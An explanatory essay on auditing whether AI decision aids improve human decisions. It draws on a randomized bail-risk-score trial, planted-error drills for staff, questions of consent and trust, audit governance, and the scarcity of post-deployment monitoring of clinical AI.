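A judge can err by accepting a signature bond from someone who goes on to commit a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. Court records cannot reveal the second mistake because of the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses the random assignment to get around this.

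The share of people who would commit no crime under a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or unnecessary cash bail. If the share of correct signature bonds rises by one point, the share of unnecessary cash bail must fall by one point. The auditor never needs to know how many people received unnecessary bail, only how the number of correct signature bonds changed:

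change in wrong decisions = change in bonds followed by a crime − change in bonds followed by no crime

In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, for example, 211 of 943 people (22.4%) got a signature bond without the score and then committed a new crime, while 494 (52.4%) got one and did not. With the score, these figures were 202 of 948 (21.3%) and 503 (53.1%). Harmful leniency fell by 1.1 points and unnecessary bail by 0.7, so wrong decisions fell by about 1.7 points in total (the two components are rounded). But a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 9-point fall to a 5.5-point rise. The fuller analysis in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which uses slightly updated data and adjusts for differences between the people in each group, also found no significant improvement.

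The sum treats both mistakes as equally bad, but a court could weigh them differently. The data also cannot distinguish a modest benefit from modest harm, so the result does not establish that the score was useless. Following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' decisions did, which suggests that their frequent disagreement with it often helped. The analysis also found that the best simple rule was to show judges the score only for people with several high risk ratings, but this would have cut the rate of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

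The interim data cover about 40% of the trial's cases, all from one county, and the tool is much simpler than today's AI systems. The trial's design would work equally well for a new system.

### Consent, fairness and trust

Staff may object that their employer is deceiving them. The employer can tell them that it will plant a few errors each year and will not use the results in appraisals, then ask them to agree to this without knowing when the errors will appear. Hunter and colleagues warn that people who expect a trick at any moment may become anxious, and recommend monitoring morale. Patients and claimants have a stronger claim to protection because they gain little from the test. An independent ethics board should review any test on live cases, as Harvard University's did for the Dane County trial.

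Withholding an output from some cases is not clearly unfair when nobody knows whether the tool helps, because it may harm the people whose outputs are shown. That justification no longer holds once there is good evidence of benefit. A hospital, for example, should not hide marks that help radiologists find more cancers. It could instead show the marks after the radiologist has recorded a first reading, which measures influence less cleanly but deprives no patient of them.

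Another compromise is to withhold fewer outputs, which makes the estimate less precise. If the clinic had withheld only 200 of its 2,000 outputs and seen the same referral rates, the interval would have run from about −1 to 13 points, and the clinic could not have ruled out zero influence.

Planted errors may also damage trust in the system. At one in 1,000, they would raise the error rate that staff experience from 1% to about 1.1%, which is too small a change to justify working differently. At one in 20, staff would be right to trust the outputs less. Hunter and colleagues add that people who have failed a drill may overcorrect and reject good advice, or turn to unmonitored AI tools on the internet. They recommend a debriefing that explains when the system makes mistakes and when it helps.

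Finally, staff learn to spot tests. A test built from a closed claim may contain an old date that gives it away, and colleagues will warn each other about a familiar mistake. The auditor can change the errors regularly and, after each round, ask some officers to guess which claims were tests. If they guess much better than chance, the catch rate is weak evidence of how they handle ordinary claims.

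### Who should run the audit, and when

Large organisations could run drills themselves, while smaller ones might hire specialists, as already happens with tests that use fake scam emails. Neither the person who bought the system nor the person who manages the staff should mark the results. Experienced officers would still need to write realistic errors and agree on the right answers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) recommends that public bodies record who justifies an assessment of an AI system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

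The council should set that trigger before the test. For example, it could promise to act if the whole confidence interval for the catch rate is below 75%. Catching 12 of 20 errors would not trigger action, because the interval extends to 78%, but catching 60 of 100 would.

The first audit should be a silent trial before launch, in which the system produces outputs in its real setting but nobody uses them. This tests the system's accuracy and, if the council keeps a record of the decisions made at the time, provides a baseline of unaided judgement. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for Alzheimer's scans, recommends a silent study followed by a comparison of clinicians working with and without AI. A reasonable schedule after launch would be a test after a few months, one each year, and another whenever the model, the screen or the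 caseload changes substantially.

A poor result has several possible causes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided, which helps distinguish a lack of skill from a failure to check.

| Without the output | With the output | Likely problem | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most get the case right | Most miss the planted error | Staff can check but do not | Reduce the caseload or make checking easier |
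| Most get the case wrong | Most miss the planted error | Staff lack skill or evidence | Provide training or better access to the file |
| Most get the case right | Most catch the error but also reject correct outputs | Under-reliance | Show staff where the system is reliable |

Changing working conditions is often better than trying to correct individuals. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, cites a study of fake threat images in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Retraining would not have made their shifts less tiring. The dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says that EU rules limit each spell of X-ray screening to 20 minutes, but that little is known about how performance changes over that time.

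Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with a simple warning for anyone who misses an error, then a training course for those who keep missing them. If the problem is widespread, they recommend redesigning the process or, in extreme cases, removing the AI. A single missed error is weak evidence about a person, so the warning should be informal. If the audit finds that a system strongly influences decisions without improving them, the council could stop showing the system's output for the affected cases while it investigates.

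### How common these tests are

Tests of this kind seem to be rare outside aviation. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. Yesil concludes that post-launch monitoring was "entirely absent", but hospitals may have done monitoring that the studies didn't report. Another review, *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that studies often report clinical staff's involvement selectively.

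*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial at several hospitals that collected feedback from doctors and nurses during deployment. DHInsights reports that Duke Health runs some tools in the background before clinicians see them, and that Vanderbilt monitors more than 300 live models on a dashboard. These practices can expose a failing model, but none measures how much a working one changes clinicians' decisions. Staff are also unlikely to report a wrong output they believed.

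Guidance is scarce as well. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on the subject, only one of which was a guideline. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Even basic trials are unusual. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the AI devices authorised in the US by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial.

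Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff missing mistakes made by models that are usually right. In UK airports, regulation already provides for fake threat images in cabin baggage screening, and QinetiQ has supported the programme for more than 20 years.
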